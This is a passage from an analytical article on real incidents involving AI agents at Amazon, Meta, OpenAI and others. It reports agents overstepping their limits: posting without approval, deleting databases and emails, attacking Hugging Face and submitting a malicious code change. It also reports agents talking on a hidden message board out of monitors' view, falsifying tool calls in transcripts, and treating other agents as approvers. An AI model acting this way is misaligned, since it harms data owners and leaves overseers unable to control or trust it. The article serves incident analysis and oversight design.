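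Employees also told the newspaper that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, had been involved in a second, earlier outage. Amazon initially said that both incidents were user error and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, it calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements can be consistent if the second incident affected only internal systems, but Amazon has not explained what happened.

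### An unapproved forum post at Meta

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the advice was wrong and that, after an employee acted on it, staff had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours. Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled".

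Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton disputed that the agent had caused the exposure. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), Clayton said that the agent had only provided an answer, that a footer labelled it as automated, and that the engineer who followed the advice could have made other checks.

The public accounts don't establish whether Meta's software was supposed to ask before posting. The agent's settings and a log of its requests to the engineer would show this. Asking the engineer to approve the post might have prevented the incident if the engineer had noticed the error. But the data became accessible only when a person acted on the advice, so having a second person review that action would have been a more reliable safeguard, whoever had written the advice.

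### Messages that no diagram would include

In all five incidents, investigators at least knew which agent to examine. OpenAI's incident in July 2026 was harder to investigate because the agents communicated in a way nobody had planned. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Many of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitor that watched only the intended message paths would have missed every message, because none of those paths connected these agents. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was not aware of the attack while it was happening.

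METR, an independent evaluator, reconstructed the exchanges mainly from a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, both supplied by OpenAI. The agents had set up the board in a shared store of software packages, and each transcript contained one agent's actions and reasoning. By matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators recovered the links between sending and receiving that a trace would normally contain.

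They also tested how complete the evidence was by searching the transcripts for the action that had written each of 100 random messages. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant board activity. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

Neither the transcripts nor the message board was a fully reliable record. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the machines that stored it, and METR could not rule out later edits. Regular digests sent to an outside archive would have exposed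 changes to older messages.

The investigation also covered a malicious change that an agent had submitted to a private code repository. One of the language models METR used to analyse the transcripts suggested that an earlier analysis might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board". The board consisted of other agents, none of which had authority over the repository. A company that uses a model to review approvals should therefore give it the list of authorised people and not let it infer authority from the agents' messages.

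None of these incidents clearly involved a valid approval that someone could not prove later. The nearest example is Manji's startup, where nobody can now tell which of 71 approvals he personally gave.

### What incident reports leave out

A handful of incidents can show that a failure is possible, and sometimes how it happened, but not how common it is. Nobody has published the number of agents with permission to delete a production database, or how often an approval gate stopped one. The Decoder reported that after the Hugging Face attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. Systematic logs would give a better idea of how often these incidents occur, at least within those companies.

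Many of the available accounts also come from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers when he published his post. Abdelwahab recommended Railway's own tools for agents in the reply, and Amazon sells Kiro. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge their motives or how much they saw. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

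Details also change when other publications repeat them. Crane described 30 hours without an answer about recovery. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* called this a "30-hour outage", although he had already restored an old backup. A Reuters story carried by the radio station WIXX dated both of Amazon's alleged outages to December, but the original article dated only one to that month.

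Incident databases can preserve errors. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", but Lemkin got his data back. In the OpenClaw case, OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The email provider's log could show how many were deleted. Both OECD summaries are labelled as AI-generated. The AI Incident Database entry on Kiro includes press reports and Amazon's rebuttal, so the reports it lists should not be counted as independent confirmations.

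Publicised failures also tend to be ones that people noticed because data disappeared, a service stopped or staff saw files they should not have seen. If the site manager approved their own order and the right supplier received the right amount, nothing would look wrong. Only comparing bank debits with approvals and the list of authorised people would reveal the problem. The lack of such cases in the news therefore doesn't show that they are rare.
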